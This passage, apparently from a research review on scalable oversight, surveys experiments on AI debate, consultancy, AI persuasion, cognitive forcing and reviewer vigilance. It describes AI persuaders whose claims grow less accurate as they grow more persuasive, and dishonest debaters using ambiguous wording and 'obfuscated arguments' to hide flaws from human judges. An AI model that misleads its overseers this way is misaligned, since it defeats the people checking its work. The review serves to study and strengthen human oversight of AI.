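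Judges were poor at noticing the devices. About 55% of those who read a manipulated debate reported some bias in it, but so did 49% of those who read a debate without a device. Only 30% identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the kind of device. Judges who said they were familiar with a device were swayed by it as much as anyone else.

The judges who identified the manipulated side chose it less often than the others (48% compared with 63%). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising a device may lead people to discount the argument. But they asked judges about bias only after the verdict, so judges may have been more likely to call a side biased if they had already rejected it. The judges who identified the manipulated side were also no better than the others at identifying the culprit.

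### Limits of the debate experiment

The researchers first tested each manipulated debate on six LLM judges. They kept it only if the device moved at least one judge towards the manipulated side and none away from it, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore come from devices that had already worked on an LLM judge. Jargon or padding that appears in an answer by chance may affect people less. Training a model to win debates might also select for devices that work, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

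A more serious limit is that the other debater could not respond to the changed wording. To keep everything else constant, the researchers left that debater's speeches as they were in the unmanipulated debate. If the manipulated side offered a false choice between two explanations, its opponent could not point out a third. The case for debate rests largely on such replies, so the experiment shows how wording affects judges when nobody objects to it.

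The raw percentages also fit the equation imperfectly. Participants chose side A 71% of the time when neither side had a device, 67% when A had one and 50% when B had one, so giving A a device did not raise its share. The equation assumes that a device helps both sides equally (on the logit scale), which puts A's share without devices at 61% instead of 71%. Chance may explain the mismatch, because only 72 people read a debate without devices and their 71% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The comparison between devices on A and devices on B is more reliable because it draws on about 150 people for each.

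The experiment also used only four stories. The interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points reflects chance differences between participants, but not the possibility that other stories would have given different results.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates without devices, the difference was larger, at 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order and say that their design balanced order. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, but the same side went first in every debate about a given story, so the comparison is also between two different pairs of stories.

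The stories seem to have differed in difficulty. Among participants who explained their verdicts, 72% and 66% were right in the two stories where the truthful side spoke first, compared with 51% and 29% in the other two. In the necklace story, 85% of those who relied mainly on physical evidence, such as the heel marks, were right, compared with 25% of the rest. Participants hardly ever cited physical evidence in the two stories where the truthful side spoke second, perhaps because those stories had fewer useful physical clues.

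If order had no effect and two stories were just easier, random assignment would still put both in the truth-first group one time in six. The reported significance level, below 0.001, doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that each judge provides independent evidence about order. Debating each story in both orders would separate the two explanations.

### Persuasion in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used much larger experiments to measure how far AI systems can change people's political opinions. The researchers had 76,977 British adults take part in text conversations. Most participants talked with one of 19 language models that argued for a position on a political issue. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their later ratings with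 those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Instructions based on other theories of persuasion, such as storytelling or appeals to people's moral values, worked less well. Models also tended to be more persuasive in conditions where they made more checkable factual claims, with each additional claim associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change.

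Overall, 81% of these claims were accurate, according to an LLM fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. But changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also used a reward model to choose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least a dozen. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

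False claims may have been a by-product of making more claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. This test was weak because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points, but the researchers also found no sign across all their conditions that false claims added to persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims.

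Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI systems with human persuaders. The 6,923 people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. On political issues, the AI systems beat each human group by the following margins:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 8.2 points |
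| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 points |

The conditions favoured the debaters, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. 43 of them were also coached, spending another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. In a separate experiment, an AI system raised more money for a charity than professional canvassers did.

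Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. The researchers changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more, but the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. The AI used fewer emphatic expressions than people did, so confident wording did not explain its lead.

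Hackenburg and colleagues offer several reasons why more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Only in this last explanation is the number a cue that people use instead of checking the arguments, and the experiments don't distinguish between the explanations.

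People did not seem to notice when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with people feeling they had learned a lot as accurate claims were.

### Changing a mind and misleading a judge

Someone whose agreement with a housing policy rises from 40 to 54 may have learned something relevant rather than made a mistake. The scale has no right answer, so researchers can't count how often she accepts false claims or rejects true ones. They also can't compare her 14-point rise in agreement with the 8.6-point shift in the detective debates, which is a change in how often judges chose one side. Some changes of opinion did resemble changed verdicts. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who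 had opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

The participants also weren't asked or paid to find the false claims, and they heard only one side. Their failure to notice inaccuracies is a reason to worry about judges, but it doesn't measure how well people check claims when that is their job.

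The effects on opinion also faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is less reassuring for training than for an election a year away, because developers record a rater's verdict as soon as she gives it.

Having to tell the truth may constrain a persuader more on questions of fact than on questions of policy. People can argue for either side of most policies using true statements, but someone defending a false answer may soon run out of true things to say. Consistent with this, Costello and colleagues found that telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. But banning false statements does not always keep judges from being misled. Debaters in the study by Liu and colleagues also had to keep to the facts, and many judges still convicted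 the wrong suspect, because facts about large pockets can support a false accusation.

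## Whether hearing an opposing argument helps

In an ordinary debate, unlike in the detective debates, the opponent can reply to misleading wording. For example, a second system might point out faults to the code rater in the first system's account of the program. Whether this makes her verdict more accurate depends on what the second system can show her.

### A debate step by step

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues used a procedure that later studies adapted. The judge sees a question about a story she has not read, with two possible answers, and the experimenters assign one answer to each debater at random. Before anyone argues, she states how likely she thinks each answer is. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and debaters take turns writing up to 750 characters each. Up to 250 of a debater's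 characters may be quotations, which the software highlights to show that they match the story word for word.

On her turn, the judge can ask a question or say what she finds unconvincing. She also updates her probabilities and decides whether to stop or pay for another round. She sees the debaters' speeches only when both have finished, because the one defending the wrong answer often takes longer. Her score is

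$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05t$$

where $p$ is the probability she finally gives to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. A well-calibrated judge can expect about −0.88 if she is 70% sure and −0.72 if she is 80% sure, so a round that takes her from one to the other is worth its cost. Each debater's score depends only on the probability she gives to that debater's answer.

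In consultancy, a single adviser gets twice the space per turn, so the judge can receive as much text per round as in a debate. Other researchers fix the number of rounds or have both debaters write simultaneously in every round. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided alternating turns in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* because earlier evidence suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second.

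Suppose the code rater has to choose between two accounts of the customer-list program. One debater claims that the program always keeps the newer record. The opponent replies that it compares dates as text, and asks her to sort "9 March" and "10 March" as a computer sorts text, one character at a time. She probably wouldn't have thought of this test herself, but she can do it without understanding the program, and the result counts against the first account.

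But the first debater might object in turn that line 40 turns the dates into numbers before comparing them. This is false, but if the rater can't read line 40, she has heard two confident objections and can't tell which is sound. An opposing argument helps her only if it leads to something she can check, and if the debater with the right answer can give her something to check more often than the other debater can.

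A judge may also learn something when the opponent has no objection. Michael and colleagues suggest that a debater's claim becomes more credible if the opponent fails to refute it, whereas a consultant has no opponent and must rely on quotations. This reasoning works only if the opponent would have found any flaw in the claim.

### The first studies, with the text at hand

The earliest of these experiments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions, mostly about science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer.

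The judges were 194 crowd workers who had 90 seconds to choose between two answers, with the story always available. In one condition they had only the story, in another they also saw both writers' excerpts, and in a third they saw the excerpts and the arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the excerpts but no arguments. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments. The researchers thought debate might need more than one turn, since the writers had worked independently and neither argument addressed the other's weaknesses.

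In a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether an opposing argument helps. They had 10 writers produce a counter-argument to each existing argument. They kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement and the option to abstain. Judges who saw only the story and the excerpts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. Those who also saw the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the researchers gave judges more reason to abstain, the proportion of wrong answers was almost the same with and without arguments. None of the differences between the conditions with and without arguments was significant.

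One question was about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same speech, in which the ship warns that its masters will be displeased if a passenger arrives damaged. The writer defending the right answer added that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove this, so a judge would have to read the whole story to be sure.

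These were hard tests for debate because the judges could search the story themselves, and the comparison group already had the excerpts that both sides had chosen. The experiments therefore measured what arguments add to evidence. The arguments had no detectable benefit, but an experiment with sixteen judges could not have detected a small one.

### Debates about hidden stories

Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection but did not let judges read the stories. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 students from the New York University debate team and six members of the research team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a significant difference. They also reached a verdict sooner in debates, after an average of 2.7 rounds compared with 4 in consultancies.

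Consultants defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent would have had every reason to quote that evidence. Judges in human consultancies scored −1.24 on average, which is worse than if they had said 50% at the start and stopped. The average in human debates was −0.89.

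In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. A quarter of the mistaken judges had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Judges usually ruled against a debater they caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to. This occasionally worked against the right answer, because debaters defending it sometimes misread the story, and at least one lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

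The comparison was not fully controlled. The researchers collected debates from February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, and the set of debaters changed in the meantime. They also treated every session as independent in their significance test, although the same 19 people took part repeatedly.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. As a consultant, GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it defended the right answer. GPT-4 also debated poorly, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% for people.

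Khan and colleagues got a better result from language models a few months later. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and the researchers used a model to select the one most likely to persuade a judge. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with 60% unaided. This selection step may explain why these debaters succeeded where GPT-4 had not, although the models and judges also differed.

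The debates ran for three rounds. Judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read the finished transcript. This surprised the researchers, because questions should let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. The judges' mistakes resembled those in Michael and colleagues' study. After debates, they most often erred because the side with the right answer argued weakly, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. After consultancies, the most common cause was that judges failed to get key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

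### Ambiguous words and hidden flaws

A quotation can settle a dispute about a story in a sentence or two, but disputes in science are often harder to settle. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano found this in 2020 when they tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. In *Debate update*, they describe several tactics that let a dishonest debater escape refutation. One was to say something ambiguous early on and choose its meaning later, depending on which part of the argument was attacked.

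For example, a debater might claim that the program "processes dates in order". The judge takes this to mean from earliest to latest. When the opponent produces the 9 March example, the debater says it meant the order in which the dates appear in the file.

Barnes and Christiano's remedy was *cross-examination*. The organisers save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. Because the copy was saved before the debate moved on, it can't choose the meaning that best suits the part of the argument now in dispute. If it answers "earliest to latest", it has made a false claim. If its answer conflicts with what the debater says later, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. The method works only with AI debaters, because a human can't be copied.

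Cross-examination does not help when the honest debater can't find the flaw. In the prime-counting example, the opponent could always tell which half of the count was false. Barnes and Christiano consider a different question, whether RSA-2048, a very large number, has any smaller prime factors. A quick test shows that it does without revealing them, and the honest debater offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that no factor is below X and none is above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but would have to find a factor to say which, and factoring such numbers is extremely hard.

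Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing. But they could construct similar arguments, which they call *obfuscated arguments*, for every physics question they studied. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for that claim, then repeats this many times with other claims. If the answer is wrong, some of these claims will be false, but neither debater knows which.

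If an argument has 200 steps and two are false, a judge who checks ten at random has only about a 10% chance of finding a false one. She can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long. Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments about the physics questions had 20 or 30 steps before they were half complete, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. If she were 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps, she should be only 37% sure that the whole argument is sound.

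In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is reliable and the other says contains a mistake somewhere. The honest debater would have to convince the judge that the opponent could have found a mistake if there were one. Theorists have continued to work on this problem, and AISI describes it as an obstacle for existing procedures that break a question into smaller ones.

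The experiments on stories did not test judges against obfuscated arguments. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest debaters may have a winning strategy that their participants never discovered. In Barnes and Christiano's unstructured debates, it was less clear that obfuscation was useful, because dishonest debaters had easier tricks.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on COVID-19, a subject on which people already have opinions, unlike a story they have never read. Its 68 judges, recruited from 650 people, were split evenly between those who accepted mainstream views of COVID-19 and those who were sceptical of them. The judges decided whether a claim was true, spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then decided again. The systems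 cited sources, and the judges could ask questions. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts over 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. The paper reports that debate helped mainstream judges most, but this is relative to consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

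Judges' general views also predicted their accuracy less well than one might expect. Both groups began with similar accuracy because the claims were specific. For example, someone who believes masks work may still reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks.

Among mainstream judges, debate did better than consultancy mainly because the opponent kept people who started out right from being persuaded to change their answer. These judges abandoned the correct answer in 13% of debates and 36% of consultancies. Judges who started out wrong corrected themselves about equally often, in 43% of debates and 42% of consultancies. All four rates are calculated from the published percentages.

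The benefit of debate over consultancy depends on how often the consultant defends a falsehood. Across all judges, 84% of verdicts were right when the consultant argued for the truth, a higher share than after a debate, but only 37% were right when the consultant argued for a falsehood. If these rates held, consultancy would match debate once the consultant argued for the truth about 70% of the time. This helps explain why open consultancy has been hard to beat.

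Debate would still have an advantage as a training signal. The judge sided with the consultant in 84% of sessions where the consultant was right and 63% where it was wrong, so arguing for the right answer raised the consultant's chance of winning by 21 points. In debates, the right side won 70% of the time and the wrong side 30%, a difference of 40 points.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues looked for questions that have a definite answer but that many people get wrong. They chose ten scientific and technological topics and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. In one pair about supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the country supported exploratory research and then lost interest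 because such flights were not viable. Someone who believes that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the false statement.

The participants, recruited through Prolific, first answered a question about the general topic. Carro and colleagues call those who answered correctly *grounded* and the others *erroneous*, and aimed for equal numbers of each. Participants then chose one of the two specific statements, read a debate or talked to a consultant, and chose again. Each participant judged only one case. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words. The participants knew less than the model, but the experiment used no hidden text and no software to verify quotations.

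| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Debate, grounded | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 12.8% | 4.3% |
| Debate, erroneous | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 28.9% | 4.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Accuracy rose significantly after debate (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), while the small fall after consultancy was not significant. But the debate group started below chance, and afterwards 53 of its 92 members (57.6%) were right, which is not clearly better than guessing. Random guessing would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time, by a calculation from these counts that Carro and colleagues do not report. The consultancy group's final accuracy was 48.8%, and the difference between the two groups could also easily be due to chance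 (p is about 0.25 by a similar calculation).

A group that starts with more wrong answers has more to correct, so it is fairer to compare how often people changed their minds. Of the 54 judges who were wrong before the debate, 19 switched (35%), while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched (11%). In consultancy, 41% of those who were wrong switched, as did 44% of those who were right. If each group had started evenly split and switched at the same rates, accuracy would have reached about 62% after debate and 49% after consultancy. By this estimate, the debate group's low starting accuracy made its gain about four points larger than it would have been from an even start, and its final accuracy lower. The tendency to switch towards the truth is therefore better evidence for debate than the final accuracy.

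Other features of the design weaken the comparison. Judges questioned the consultant but only read the debate, although Khan and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters little. The consultancy group had 48 grounded and 32 erroneous judges, so it started with an advantage. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate corrects the general belief behind a mistake. Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then judged a different pair of statements on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as the judges who answered about the statement they had seen debated. The researchers say this suggests that the benefit carries over. But 58.4% was not significantly above chance either. The 95% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 15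 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the benefit could carry over fully or very little.

### Language models as judges

The results are more mixed when a language model replaces the human judge. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, LLM judges that couldn't read the stories were right 76% of the time after debates, 54% after consultancies and 48% unaided. The researchers also varied how persuasive the speakers were, mostly by choosing the best of several drafts. More persuasive debaters made the LLM judge more accurate, because the side with the right answer improved more, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

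Kenton and colleagues found that debate's advantage is much less reliable when the judge can see everything the debaters see. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of that study, debate could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. Carro and colleagues also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, which found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

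Carro and colleagues gave their own debates to several LLM judges. Accuracy rose significantly for GPT-5.2, from 84.8% to 90.4%. It fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though this drop was not quite significant, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small open model Gemma-3-4B. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be misled by it.

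To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed some LLM judges to hold a false view of the topic. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before debates to 8.1% afterwards, whereas human judges with mistaken beliefs had improved by 24 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% under the same kind of instruction. These results are a poor guide to how people respond when a debate contradicts them, because an instruction to hold a belief may not work like a belief. The prompt told the model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

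### What the gain depends on

The table lists the studies that compared debate with consultancy using human judges. Where two starting figures appear, the first is for the debate group.

| Study | What judges lacked | Before or unaided | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Hidden story | About 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Hidden story | About 50% | 78% | 80% |
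| Khan and colleagues | Hidden story | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Expertise on COVID-19 | 63%, 61% | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the topic | 41%, 51% | 58% | 49% |

Debate improved accuracy most where judges lacked a text and the debaters could quote it. Accuracy rose by about 30 points with hidden stories, and by 7 and 16 points in the other two studies. Much of the benefit may come from the quotations rather than the reasoning around them. Parrish and colleagues' judges did no better with arguments once they had both sides' excerpts, and many of the mistakes in consultancy happened because the adviser withheld a passage that an opponent would have supplied. An experimenter could test this by showing judges of a hidden story only the quotations from a debate. If they did as well as judges who read the whole exchange, the opponent would be useful mainly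 as a source of evidence. In that case, an opponent could help the code rater only by pointing to the right line, because she already has all two hundred in front of her.

Whether judges started out wrong is a less useful explanation. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges with erroneous beliefs gained more than those with grounded beliefs, but they also had more room to improve, and neither group's gain was significant by itself. Judges in the hidden-story studies gained the most, though they had almost no prior beliefs to correct. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the opponent helped mainstream judges keep their right answers more than it helped them correct their wrong ones.

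The effect of the capability gap is the least certain, because none of these experiments varied it for human judges. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap is moderate, because a judge nearly as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them and a far less capable one can't follow them. Some of their LLM results fit this, but their human judges did benefit, even though they presume the gap was largest for those judges. They also used judges' confidence before the debate as a rough proxy for the gap. The less confident judges gained about four points more, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

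A wider gap in expertise between the debaters and the judge could also make a long argument with a hidden flaw more effective, because the judge would have to take more of its steps on trust. Researchers could measure this by having the same debaters argue about the same programs before judges with no programming experience, one year of experience, and ten years of experience.

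## Effort, attention and help with checking

A judge who can follow every step of an argument may still not check every step. Suppose the code rater has sixty answers to review in an eight-hour day, and testing one properly takes half an hour. She can test sixteen of them or skim them all. Checking takes effort, and people ration their effort. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

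Easier checks and better pay made people check more in the maze experiments. Developers can also change the procedure so that a judge has to think before she accepts an answer, or give her an AI assistant that does some of the checking.

### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a procedure to discourage people from quickly accepting an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this. In one, people had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

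The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to cut the carbohydrates in each by choosing an ingredient to replace and then a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one also showed when the AI was uncertain. The table covers only the choice of ingredient to replace.

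| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% and did not differ significantly. But people without the AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals, so a wrong suggestion still did a lot of harm. When Buçinca and colleagues also counted the substitute, the drop in overreliance, from 30% to 26%, was not significant.

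Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. People made fewer mistakes when the AI was wrong, so they must have made more when it was right. By a rough calculation from the averages, they accepted about 72% of its right suggestions with an immediate explanation and 67% with forcing. Forcing made them more cautious in general, but also somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones (sensitivity rose from about 0.2 to 0.5). Even so, they rejected wrong suggestions at only about 1.6 times the rate of right ones, and they needed to reject them at three times the rate to beat the AI.

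Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least, so a company that chooses a design by user satisfaction might choose one that makes the AI's errors harder to catch.

The researchers also measured *need for cognition*, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing cut overreliance from 77% to 57% among people above the median and from 50% to 37% among the rest, though the second drop was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think hard, and could widen the gap between them and others. The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, both groups got significantly better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 points among those above the median and 17 among the rest. But only those above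 the median improved significantly when the substitute was scored too.

### Forcing on other tasks

Answering before seeing the AI's answer does not always help. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked 298 people to predict from a table of grades and personal data whether university students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was wrong about 4 of the 15 students. Half of the participants saw its prediction immediately, and half made their own prediction first. Those who answered first were significantly more likely to accept the AI's wrong predictions. The estimated effect would raise a 50% acceptance rate to about 61%.

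Spillner and colleagues suggest that the effort of making a first choice left people more open to the AI's suggestion, although one might expect them to defend their choice. The estimate rests on only four students' records, and participants had no bonus for accuracy.

The two tasks also differ in whether people can find the AI's error by looking again. Someone who studies a photograph of a meal may notice rice that the AI missed. A student's grades don't settle whether the student will drop out, so a person who thinks harder about them may still have no way to find the error. If this difference explains the results, forcing, like explanations, helps only where the judge can check the answer if she tries. An experiment that gave the same participants both kinds of task could test this.

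Results are also mixed for professionals and clinical decisions. Spillner and colleagues cite a study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had answered first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people low in need for cognition. PSNet's *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (2019), a summary on a US patient-safety website, describes a randomised trial of a debiasing exercise for doctors that did not involve AI. The doctors believed the exercise helped, but it did not make their diagnoses more accurate.

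A gentler kind of forcing is to show only part of the AI's solution and leave the person to work out the rest. For example, a model could show the code rater how its program reads one date and let her work out how it reads the next. *AI Watchdog* reports that partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it more. This fits the maze experiments, in which people could check a complete route quickly. A partial solution makes people do some of the thinking themselves, but it also gives them less to check.

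### When errors are rare

The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the cases in both of the main forcing experiments. A rater who supervises a good model may see hundreds of right answers for every wrong one, and two older lines of research suggest that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

The *vigilance decrement* is a decline in detection over a long period of watching. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist studying why radar operators missed signals late in a watch, described a test of it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). For two hours, observers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps. They had to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last, although the jumps were no harder to see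 as the session went on.

The *low-prevalence effect* depends on how often the target appears, not on how long the person has been watching. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures cluttered with other objects, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

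Signal detection theory shows why someone might miss more errors without becoming any worse at recognising them. If a share $e$ of answers is wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the response criterion that gives a judge the fewest mistakes is

$$c = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1-e}{e}\right)}{d'}$$

The table shows this for a judge with a sensitivity of 2, much higher than the values calculated for people in the experiments on AI explanations.

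| Share of answers that are wrong | Best criterion ($c$) | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 2% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

Her ability is the same in every row. When errors are rare, she needs much stronger evidence before a rejection is more likely to be right than wrong, so she lets most errors through. This policy is sensible if the aim is to be right as often as possible, but not if she is employed to catch the rare errors.

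Suppose instead that missing an error is 99 times as bad as rejecting a right answer. When 1% of answers are wrong, her best criterion is zero again. In 10,000 answers, she would catch 84 of the 100 wrong ones but also reject about 1,570 right ones. About 95% of her rejections would be mistaken, and someone would have to spend time sorting them out. A rater who sees that many of her rejections overturned may well start rejecting fewer answers.

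In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues concluded that the rarity of targets had shifted people's criterion without changing their sensitivity. Several attempts to get people to adopt a better criterion failed, but short bursts of practice with common targets and feedback after each picture worked. People then kept the better criterion through a period with rare targets and no feedback. An AI developer could copy this by mixing known errors into a rater's work and telling her afterwards which ones she missed.

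The experiments on both effects used dials and pictures, so applying the results to people who read AI arguments is an extrapolation. Researchers do not appear to have tested either effect directly on such readers, though some have raised the question. Zhang and colleagues note that studies of AI-assisted decisions commonly give people up to 50 tasks in a row, and they suspect that people become complacent as the series goes on. Reading an argument might keep people more alert than watching a pointer does. But people checking an argument know less about what they are looking for than people searching a picture for a tool, because a flaw in an argument can take almost any form. A fair test would give raters several hundred explanations, vary the share of wrong ones between groups, and compare how often each group caught the same planted errors.

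### Models that write critiques

A developer can also train a second model, called a *critique model*, to read a question and an answer and write comments on what is wrong with the answer. For the customer-list program, a good critique would point out the faulty date comparison. The rater still gives the verdict, but she can check a specific claim instead of searching two hundred lines.

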